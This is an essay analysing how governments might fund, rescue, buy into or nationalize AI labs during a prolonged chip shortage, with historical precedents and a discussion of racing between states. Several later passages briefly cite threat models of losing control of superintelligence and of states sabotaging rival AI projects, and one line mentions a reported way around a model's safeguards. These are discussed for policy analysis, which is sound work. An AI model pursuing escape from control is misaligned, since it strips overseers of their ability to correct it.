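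A lack of engineers and machines might make the factory budget hard to spend. The cost of supporting labs is even less certain, because private investors might still cover all of it, or more labs might need help.

### Public debt depends partly on AI

Many governments would enter a drought with high debts. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that debt was rising relative to GDP around the world, leaving governments less able to respond to future shocks. They were also borrowing for shorter periods, so they would have to refinance sooner, possibly at higher interest rates. In November the Bank reported that worries about public debt had grown and that government bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in two decades.

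Investors expect AI to make this debt easier to carry by raising economic growth. The effect of growth follows from a standard formula:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ (*r* − *g*) × *d* + primary deficit

Here *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the average interest rate on that debt, and *g* is the growth rate of GDP. Both rates include inflation. The primary deficit is the government's deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP.

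US government debt held by investors is about 100% of GDP. If expected growth fell by a quarter of a percentage point, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about $80 billion a year to keep its debt on the same path. That is about half the bill in the example above. A fall of a full percentage point would require about $320 billion a year.

A fall in AI shares could also reduce tax revenue. US federal revenue from individual income tax fell by about a fifth between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com crash, although tax cuts and a recession also contributed.

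Losses at AI companies could reach governments more quickly through financial markets. The Bank of England warned in November that investors who lost heavily on shares might also sell government bonds, Dow Jones reported. Hedge funds are the main concern because they buy many government bonds with borrowed money. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI valuations as dependent on very ambitious profit forecasts and calls action to reduce government deficits "overdue". Governments and AI companies could therefore find it harder to borrow at the same time.

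But a drought could also make government borrowing cheaper. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data center operators will together borrow more through bonds in 2026 than the British government will. It thinks AI investment may be pushing up inflation-adjusted interest rates. If these companies borrowed less, some of their lenders would probably buy government bonds instead, as investors did on December 4 when they sold AI shares.

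In the Bank of England's model of an AI crash, debt rose relative to GDP, but the markets for US and British government bonds kept working well. The Bank warns that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. The United States could probably still borrow during a peacetime drought. France would be at greater risk, because investors already doubted its public finances in 2026.

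### The cost of a war over Taiwan

A war would strain government budgets much more. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or about 9.6% of GDP. Its January 2024 estimate was around $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

| Economy | Estimated loss of GDP in the first year of war |
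|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed from other wars) |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| United States | 6.6% |

The estimate combines the loss of chips, disruption to trade and shipping, and a shock to financial markets. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and 31% of its capacity to make less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that production of goods containing chips falls in line with chip supply. In its war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. Stockpiles could reduce the damage, but a complete halt in every industry that depends on chips would raise the global loss above 15%.

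A Chinese blockade of Taiwan without a war would cost about 5% of world GDP, according to a Bloomberg forecast cited by Chatham House.

For the United States, a loss of 6.6% of GDP is about $2.1 trillion. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so the government might collect about $360 billion less in taxes, more than twice the yearly bill in the example above. The true loss could be larger, because the estimate does not fully account for a crash in AI shares and investment.

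The military would also need more money. Bloomberg Economics expects limited stockpiles, especially American ones, to help determine how long the fighting lasts, so replacing missiles and other weapons would be urgent. The armed forces would also need chips for these weapons. AI labs would have to compete with these needs for public money.

### Governments borrow heavily in emergencies

High debts have not stopped governments from borrowing when they saw an emergency. In fiscal 2020, during the pandemic, the US government ran a deficit of about $3.1 trillion, or 15% of GDP, yet its ten-year bonds yielded less than 1% at the end of 2020. In the Second World War, its deficit exceeded 20% of GDP for three years in a row. Replacing all of the American hyperscalers' capex would take a much smaller share of GDP than either of those deficits.

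However, the Federal Reserve helped the government borrow both times. It bought government bonds on a huge scale in 2020, and during the war it kept long-term yields at or below 2.5%. It could do the same in a hardware shortage, but with more risk of inflation, because scarce chips would make many products more expensive. Major central banks were already raising interest rates in 2026 after energy prices rose.

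Investors also have to accept that the borrowing is justified. In September 2022, the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on long-term government bonds rose so quickly that the Bank of England had to buy some of the bonds. Investors would understand borrowing for a war, but they might be less willing to accept a government borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars in peacetime to support AI companies that private investors had abandoned.

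### What the Gulf funds could add

The Gulf states would depend less on borrowing because their sovereign funds hold around $5 trillion. Putting another 2% of that into AI each year would provide $100 billion. That is only about a tenth of the nine cloud companies' capex for 2026, but it would cover the $60 billion of lab losses in the example above. The funds can also decide faster than Congress.

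How much Gulf states' investment funds can spend depends on oil exports and the value of what the funds own. Oil traded at around $100 a barrel for several months in 2026, up from an average of about $68 over the previous decade, according to the Bank of England. But the price was high partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil normally passes. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that avoid the strait, while Kuwait and Qatar do not. A state that can't export its oil may need to use its fund to pay for schools and salaries at home.

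The funds also own many American shares, including some in AI companies, so an AI crash would reduce their wealth. They could still buy at low prices if they expected the chip supply to recover. A Taiwan war would make that harder, because it would cause a deep global recession that would also cut demand for the Gulf's oil.

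## Would governments rescue, buy into or nationalize AI companies?

The US government would probably start with contracts, loan guarantees and orders that companies serve it first, because it already has most of the legal powers for these. Buying a large stake in an AI lab, rescuing one or taking one over would almost certainly require a new law. Congress would be most likely to pass one during a war, or if an important lab were about to fail. Politicians and AI companies often discussed public shareholdings in 2026, but as a way to share AI profits with the public, not to replace lost private investment.

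### Defense contracts

Government agencies can buy AI services under ordinary procurement law when Congress has provided the money. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that AI companies would turn to defense and national security work after a crash, because the government would be their most reliable customer. The Pentagon had already signed contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025.

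Those contracts were worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about 250 times that, so defense work would have to grow enormously to keep a leading lab going. Chatham House also based its prediction partly on a plateau in the performance of language models, which progress in 2026 has disproved. The financial argument doesn't depend on a plateau, though. It would be strongest in a war drought, when a recession would reduce commercial demand and the military would want more computing. In a peacetime drought, businesses would compete for scarce computing time, and a lab might earn more from them than from the Pentagon.

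### Loan guarantees

In a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower can't. The Defense Production Act, a law passed during the Korean War, lets the president authorize guarantees for companies whose output is essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for using the law to subsidize favored industries. A president who wanted to declare AI data centers essential to defense would have plenty of precedents.

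Loan guarantees would be most useful for data centers waiting for chips. Suppose a neocloud owes $3 billion on an empty site. The site has an 80% chance of eventually being worth enough to repay the loan and a 20% chance of being worth only $1 billion. Ignoring interest, a guarantee has an expected cost of $400 million, which is 20% of the $2 billion shortfall. Federal budget rules generally require Congress to set aside this expected cost, not the full $3 billion.

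That makes guarantees look cheap, but if chips stayed unavailable for longer than expected, many of the guaranteed sites would fail at the same time.

A loan guarantee can work well when a company needs only a few years to recover. In 1980, Congress let the government guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. The company borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in 1983, seven years early. The government also made about $311 million from warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. But Chrysler could still build and sell cars, while an empty data center would have nothing to sell until chips arrived.

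### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act also lets the president make companies accept federal orders and fill them before other work. This power covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably make a cloud company serve it first. President Trump used the act in June 2026 to increase weapon supplies depleted by the war with Iran, as The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports.

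In a shortage, priority orders would get the government computing time by taking it from other users, but they couldn't compel a factory in Taiwan to deliver new chips. They also wouldn't let the government seize chips or cap rental prices. The original Defense Production Act included powers to requisition property and control prices, but Congress let both expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Unless Congress restored them, chip owners could keep charging high prices while the shortage lasted.

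The president can go further and control how a scarce material is distributed among civilian buyers, but only after finding that defense needs would otherwise cause serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year plus an extension of up to 180 days, or about half of a three-year shortage.

The act needs regular renewal. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to December 11. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, judging by the timing in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

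Congress could let the powers lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't sign new priority contracts during a lapse, but existing ones continue. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse during a chip emergency seems unlikely.

### Shareholdings

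The US government has recently started to buy shares in companies it considers strategic. In July 2025, the rare earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, although the act doesn't explicitly mention buying shares.

The House bill would allow such purchases only if the government ended up with less than 15% of the company and private investors wouldn't provide the money on reasonable terms. The government would also have to sell its stake as soon as commercially feasible. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August.

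In the best-known precedent, the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Intel was already due to receive that money through federal chip programs, so the deal turned promised support into a purchase of shares. By early July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, though other chip shares had also risen strongly, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

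The US government would find it harder to buy into an AI lab, because Congress has not set up a similar grant program for labs. The Defense Production Act might allow some investment, but its funds are small by AI standards. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic.

How much of a lab the government would own after a rescue depends on how far the lab's value had fallen:

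government's share = new money ÷ (value before the investment + new money)

A government that intended only to keep an AI lab running could end up owning almost half of it. Suppose a lab needs $90 billion to cover three years of losses at $30 billion a year, and the government provides it in exchange for shares. If investors value the lab at $1 trillion before the investment, the government gets about 8%. At $300 billion it gets 23%, and at $100 billion it gets 47%.

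### The shareholding debate of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed a government shareholding to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. It became a public debate in June 2026:

- **June 1.** Senator Bernie Sanders argued for a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, which they would pay in stock. A public fund would hold the shares. Sanders wanted citizens to share the profits and the government to be able to block decisions that could harm them.
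- **June 5.** Trump told reporters that a public stake in AI companies could make Americans partners in the AI boom. Supporters in the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump*.
- **June 5.** David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against "corporate-government fusion." Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports his fear that a government that owned AI companies could use their systems for surveillance and to enforce political conformity.
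- **Around July 1.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares and wanted other labs to do the same. Axios expected that such a deal would need an act of Congress.
- **July 6.** Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic had instead supported giving people investment accounts, with priority for those whose jobs AI might threaten.

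OpenAI and the government do not appear to have announced a deal since then. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made it simpler for the government to buy a stake in the company, because it could now buy shares at a public price if Congress provided the money.

None of these plans would pay a lab's bills during a shortage. If a company worth $1 trillion gave the government 5% of its shares, the public would gain $50 billion of wealth, but the company would receive no cash. The Sanders tax would also bring the company no cash, and it would halve private investors' share of any future profit. Investors might then be less willing to put in new money, particularly if they thought the government might take more later.

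A public fund would also be a poor source of emergency money. If a drought halved the value of AI companies, the fund's $50 billion stake would fall to $25 billion just when the government might want to help them. The best arguments for taking shares before a drought are therefore fairness and influence. The main objection, raised by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge in NOTUS, is that a government shareholder may hesitate to enforce safety rules that would reduce the value of its investment.

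### The rescues of AIG and General Motors

In the financial crisis of 2008, the US government became the majority owner of two large companies and later sold its shares.

| | AIG | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Insurance | Cars |
| First federal loan | September 2008, up to $85bn | December 2008, $13.4bn |
| Total support | About $182bn committed | $49.5bn invested |
| Government's largest share | 92% | 61% |
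| Sold its last shares | December 2012 | December 2013 |
| Result | Gain of about $22.7bn | Loss of about $10.5bn |

The government rescued AIG because the insurer had guaranteed huge amounts of debt held by banks, which might have failed along with it. It rescued General Motors to protect jobs and the suppliers it shared with other carmakers. An AI lab employs far fewer people than General Motors, and its failure would endanger banks less than AIG's would have, unless they had lent heavily to data centers that depended on the lab's rent.

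General Motors is the better precedent for a lab. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 and sold its good businesses to a new company largely owned by the government. The factories kept running, but the old shareholders got essentially nothing. In a hardware shortage, a government could keep a lab's models and research team together without protecting its investors.

Both companies recovered within about five years, which is why the government could sell. A lab might recover as quickly if chips returned after three years and customers still wanted its models. Otherwise, the government might be unable to sell it for many years. Britain put £45.5 billion into the bank RBS in 2008 and 2009, sold its last shares only in May 2025, and lost about £10.5 billion overall.

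The legal tools used in 2008 are mostly gone. The Federal Reserve made the AIG loan under its emergency powers, but in 2010 Congress barred it from using them to rescue an individual company. The Treasury paid for most of the General Motors rescue from a $700 billion crisis fund, which lost its authority to make new investments in October 2010. Rescuing an AI lab would need a new law, although Congress can act quickly during a market panic. The House rejected the crisis fund on September 29, 2008, and American shares fell almost 9% that day. The House passed a revised bill four days later.

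### Turning failed labs into public ones

To take full ownership of an AI company, the government would need permission from Congress and would have to pay the owners. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A separate law lets the president take over plants that refuse military orders when war is under way or imminent, but Congress wrote it for factories, and it may not cover an AI lab.

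The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which normally means market value. In 1950, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed only the legal ceiling price for pepper it had requisitioned in the Second World War, even though the owner had wanted to hold the pepper until price controls ended. If Congress capped chip rents before the government took chips, the government might therefore owe only their value under the cap. For a million of the H100s in the earlier example, that would be about $41 billion instead of $85 billion.

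A failed lab would be much cheaper to take over than a successful one. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should turn the two labs into public institutions if they fail in the financial markets. They reason that AI can be useful to the public even if it is a bad investment. Models cost a lot to train and are soon outdated, and free competitors keep prices low, so investors may lose money on services that many people want.

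One nationalization proposal would split each AI company in two. The research and product teams would become something like national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, with regulated prices. Investors would get no payout, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. Public labs would no longer need to train rival models to impress investors, so they could use less computing, which would help during a hardware shortage.

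But a shortage would weaken part of the financial argument. If no lab could train much larger models, existing models would take longer to become outdated, giving their owners more time to earn back the cost. A government that took over the labs would get the models and the staff but would still have to pay the owners of the chips the labs rent.

The low salaries could also be a serious problem, as Schneier and Sanders accept, because researchers could leave for the remaining private labs. The government could prevent some departures by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as Google.

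Refusing to pay investors would be legally safest if the lab were already bankrupt. After the AIG rescue, a large shareholder sued the government. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no right to take AIG's shares, but he awarded no damages because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the Fed's loan. An appeals court dismissed the claim on other grounds in 2017. Anthropic's owners would have a much stronger case for compensation, since the company had ample cash in late 2026.

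### Control that grows by steps

Governments seem more likely to increase their control of AI labs gradually, through contracts, rules and shareholdings, than to take them over suddenly. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that this soft nationalization has already begun. Its examples include the US government's stake in Intel and reports that India might take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. In early July 2026, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

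A shortage would give governments new reasons to intervene further. They would have to decide who got priority for scarce computing, and any lab that depended on their decision would find it hard to refuse other demands. Such influence can begin early. During the General Motors rescue, the Obama administration made the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign in March 2009, months before the government owned a majority of the shares.

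Yet Kalash defines nationalization so broadly that it includes subsidies and export controls. By that standard, much of the defense industry has been nationalized for decades, although private shareholders own it and collect the profits. Governments can also reverse these steps, as the US did when it sold its shares in AIG and General Motors. A useful test of nationalization is whether a lab could still choose its own leaders and customers if it gave up government money and computing time.

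Kalash doesn't want governments to control the labs. He would put any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, and he opposes automatic rescues. In exchange for public support, he wants governments to ask for warrants or a share of revenue, and for guarantees that essential public services would keep working if a company failed.

### Letting labs fail

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing. Sacks then said there would be no federal bailout, because the United States had at least five major AI companies and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman later said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

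The argument against a rescue would be even stronger in a shortage, because a rescue couldn't increase the number of chips. It would keep them with a lab that investors had rejected, when a more successful rival might use them better. Bankruptcy would let other companies rent the chips and hire the researchers, while the old shareholders took the loss. Labs that expected a rescue would also have less reason to keep cash in reserve or avoid risky long-term commitments.

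The argument is weaker if lenders have stopped funding the whole industry. A lab could then run out of cash even though its revenue would cover its costs once chips returned, and rivals might not have the money to buy it. General Motors was in a similar position in 2009, when no private lender would finance a bankruptcy of that size. The government could lend to a bankrupt lab as it did to General Motors, and new lenders could refinance the loan when markets recovered. But it would have to judge whether the lab was only short of cash or would never be profitable, which would be very hard in a shortage with no known end date.

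## Would government programs race less than companies do?

Government programs would probably race less than companies do against domestic competitors, but at least as hard against a rival country. A hardware shortage would weaken most of the commercial reasons to hurry but leave the military ones in place, so how hard governments race would depend a lot on whether the rival country is also short of chips.

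### Why companies and governments hurry

Racing means developing AI faster than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will develop it first. The table lists the main pressures to race, with guesses about how a prolonged hardware shortage in peacetime would change them.

| Pressure to hurry | Likely effect of a peacetime drought |
|---|---|
| **Companies** | |
| Customers can switch to a better model | Weaker, because labs would have more demand than they could serve |
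| Investors want to see progress before they put in more money | Weaker if investors accept that nobody can grow, stronger if labs compete for the little money left |
| Staff own shares and gain from a higher valuation | Weaker, because the shares would probably fall |
| Shareholders judge listed companies every quarter | Weaker for growth, stronger for profit |
| **Governments** | |
| A military rival might gain an advantage | Little changed, or stronger if the rival still gets chips |
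| Leaders want national prestige | Little changed |
| Elections reward visible success | Unclear, since voters might prefer to spend the money on something else |
| Agencies must win new money every year | Stronger, because budgets would be tighter |

A chip shortage would also change how labs race. Besides competing for researchers and existing chips, they could hurry by cutting safety tests short. Shorter tests would save scarce computing time, so a shortage wouldn't necessarily make a race safer.

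### Why public funding might slow the race

Schneier and Sanders expect nationalized labs to train fewer competing models, partly because public labs don't have to impress investors. Suppose four private labs each have a million chips and use 400,000 of them for training. If the government merged the labs and trained one model on 400,000 chips, it would free 1.2 million chips for other work.

But the merged lab could also use all 1.6 million training chips for a single model, giving it four times as much computing power. That is about a year's growth at the recent pace. A lab can normally get the same increase by waiting for new chips, but in a drought a merger would be one of the few quick ways to get it. Governments might therefore merge labs to go faster.

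Governments may also be more willing than companies to wait for results. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams tested this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A drug for patients close to death needs only a short trial, because researchers soon learn whether it extends their lives. A drug for early cancer takes much longer to test, which uses up more of its patent term. They matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. When the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, researchers ran about 9% fewer trials. The pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

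This applies only loosely to AI. AI labs depend on patents much less than drug companies do, and a funder's patience affects which research gets done more than how fast it gets done. A patient funder might pay for safety research or new chip designs that investors find too slow, and still race on everything else.

Governments aren't always patient either. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, feared that Congress would lose interest in landing on the Moon once the sense of crisis passed. He tried, mostly without success, to commit Congress and the president to long-term funding, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The dispute over this year's Genesis Mission request suggests that AI programs have the same problem.

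### Room for an agreement

The best argument for state control is that governments can make agreements with each other. Companies can't easily agree to slow down, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and they can't bind a foreign government.

Whether governments would want an agreement depends on what they think they would gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work.) *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table gives one country's payoffs. Those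 for the trust dilemma are invented for illustration.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' assumption that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could defeat any other. If that is true, they argue, winning alone is worth less than it seems. A rival might attack before the project is finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Whoever ran the project could also become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

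In the trust dilemma, let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above two thirds. A shortage that hit both countries could lower that threshold. A rival racing alone would gain less without new chips, so being left behind would do less harm. If the payoff for being left behind rose from 0 to 1, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

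The harder problem is checking that the rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. A shortage would help, since the number of chips would be almost fixed and a very large training run would have to take chips from other users. But more of the competition would move to software, where inspectors would find it hard to tell a secret breakthrough from routine research.

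Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government announcing a race gives its rival a reason to join, so it can't treat the rival's choice as already settled. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

### One national project or several labs?

In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, with a legal relationship to the government like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

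Aschenbrenner gives a reason to expect a government project to race less. Commercial competition might push private labs to rush through the period when AI starts to speed up its own development, whereas a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by a few months if safety tests gave worrying results. But he also wants the project to work as fast as possible and beat China, so it could slow down only while its lead lasted. He isn't confident that the government would be competent.

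His plan also needs hundreds of millions of GPUs, many times the roughly 40 million H100 equivalents running in late 2026. In a shortage, a national project could get more chips only by taking them from other users.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches no firm conclusion about whether a single project would reduce racing. One project would end most racing between Western labs, although teams inside it might still compete. Pooling chips might increase the American lead, which would give the United States less reason to hurry. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

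Forethought guesses that the race with China would probably intensify. It also points out that competition between private labs has some safety benefits, because labs examine each other's systems and want to look responsible. It objects to a single project mainly because that would concentrate too much power. Some readers replied that a government merger would slow progress far more than pooled chips could speed it up. If they are right, a merger might reduce racing just because it would be badly run.

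China's response would be weaker in a worldwide chip shortage, because it could merge its labs but not buy them more chips. A single Western project would therefore be somewhat less likely to start an escalating race than it was in 2024.

The most prominent objection to a national project is that rivals would try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on these grounds. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country control over the rest. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a high risk of losing control of the AI, because losing to the rival would seem worse. Hendrycks told Lawfare that a crash program looks even less sound when neither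 side can count on a substantial lead.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work. A commenter on Hendrycks' summary of the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, argued that cyberattacks can disable a data center for days or weeks at most and that there are dozens of large sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow progress rather than stop it and might escalate into war.

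The first objection would be weaker in a shortage. An attack that physically destroyed chips would do lasting damage, because nobody could replace them. This would make threats more credible, but it would also make a first strike more tempting. A government that feared a first strike would probably hide its data centers and move them onto military bases, which would make it harder for rivals to check what it was doing.

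### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Scientists raised the alarm in 1939, and President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. By then the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans didn't know that.

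In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost none of his colleagues followed him.

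The Manhattan Project also shows how secrecy can protect a program from scrutiny. An early estimate put its cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by the end of 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave it a blank check while knowing almost nothing about it. A private company that overspent by that much would have had to persuade investors to keep funding it or go bankrupt.

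Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* dates the peak in the project's staff and spending to around 1944, with a rapid fall only after the autumn of 1945. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the year of highest funding. By either account, the project did not wind down when Germany dropped out of the race.

This suggests that a government program can continue after the fear that started it has passed, particularly when the people in charge have found another use for the result. An AI project that began as a race with China might likewise continue after China had fallen far behind. The example isn't a clean test, though, because the United States was still fighting Japan and the bomb was nearly finished.

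### Apollo's early peak

The Apollo Moon program began after the Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* lists $1 million for early studies in fiscal 1961, $160 million for the program in 1962 and $617 million in 1963. By 1966, its budget was about $3 billion a year. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the total cost as $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

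Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing in July 1969. Most of the decline occurred because flying rockets costs less than designing and building them, not because the government lost interest in the race. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to this shift from development to operations.

Congress was cutting NASA's budget as well. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, as the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programs began to compete for money. NASA asked for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968, and Congress cut $517 million from that. But it hardly cut funding for the race itself. Apollo got $2,496 million, 2% less than the $2,546.5 million requested, while Apollo Applications, the program meant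 to follow it, lost 31%.

Congress kept paying for Apollo's Moon landing but cut funding for what would follow. Once Apollo had reached the Moon, the money ran out quickly, and the last crew landed in December 1972. The program had a goal that everyone could recognize. AI has no obvious equivalent, because each new model can be a reason to build the next, so a government might not know when it had won.

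Apollo also casts some doubt on the hope for agreements. In September 1963, President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government didn't take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. The Soviet Union didn't formally commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after the Americans started racing.

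Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calculates that Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, compared with $42 billion in Apollo's peak year, both adjusted for inflation. Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing, while Artemis is due to cost roughly $105 billion up to a landing planned for 2028. Part of the difference comes from cheaper commercial rockets and existing facilities. Still, both are government-funded NASA programs to land people on the Moon, and the government hurried far more during Apollo, when it feared losing to a rival. For AI, this suggests that rivalry matters more than whether the money is public or private.

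### A drought that spared one country

If a shortage hit every country equally, it would roughly freeze each one's share of the world's AI chips. The United States would keep its large lead in hardware and, by Forethought's reasoning, would have less reason to hurry. China could still catch up through better software, but not simply by building more data centers.

A shortage that spared China would be much more dangerous. Suppose TSMC stopped production while Chinese factories kept making their own, less advanced AI chips. To use invented numbers, if the United States started with ten times China's computing power and China's grew 50% a year, the lead would shrink to about three times after three years and vanish in under six. American officials would then have a reason to make the most of their lead before it disappeared. They might cut safety testing, take chips from commercial users or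 consider sabotage. China's state money, most of which has gone into making chips, would become far more valuable.

Forethought's argument predicts that the United States would relax if only China ran short of chips. Experience since October 2022 gives this little support. Export controls limited China's supply, yet in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. American labs were also racing each other, and a lead over China did nothing to stop that. And DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the lead look smaller than the difference in chips suggested.

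A market downturn could also change which countries get chips. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that a fall in AI shares would bring pressure to relax export controls. In his view, a recession would make American politicians want more trade with China, and chipmakers would ask to sell their unsold stock there. The government might even offer concessions over Taiwan. Webster wants Congress to set a minimum level of export controls in law and give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

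Part of Webster's argument depends on a surplus of chips. In a shortage, Nvidia would have no unsold stock, and American companies would want every chip it could deliver. The government would probably face pressure to keep chips at home rather than export them, and perhaps to stop exports of used ones too. The political part of the argument could still hold, because a government facing a deep recession might want a deal with China, especially if China had the only working factories.

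So far, events have not followed Webster's prediction. The United States loosened its controls in January 2026, well before the autumn sell-off, and tightened them in November, while AI shares were falling. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because there had been no recession and the political pressure he describes may take longer to build.

### States and companies racing together

If governments gain control of the labs only gradually, the likeliest outcome is that states and companies would race together.

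The Cairo Review's mid-2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how much control the two governments already had over AI labs. A US executive order in June set up a voluntary system that gives the government 30 days' access to powerful new models before their release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards. China has less need to take over its labs, since it can already steer them through licenses, state purchases and the allocation of computing power.

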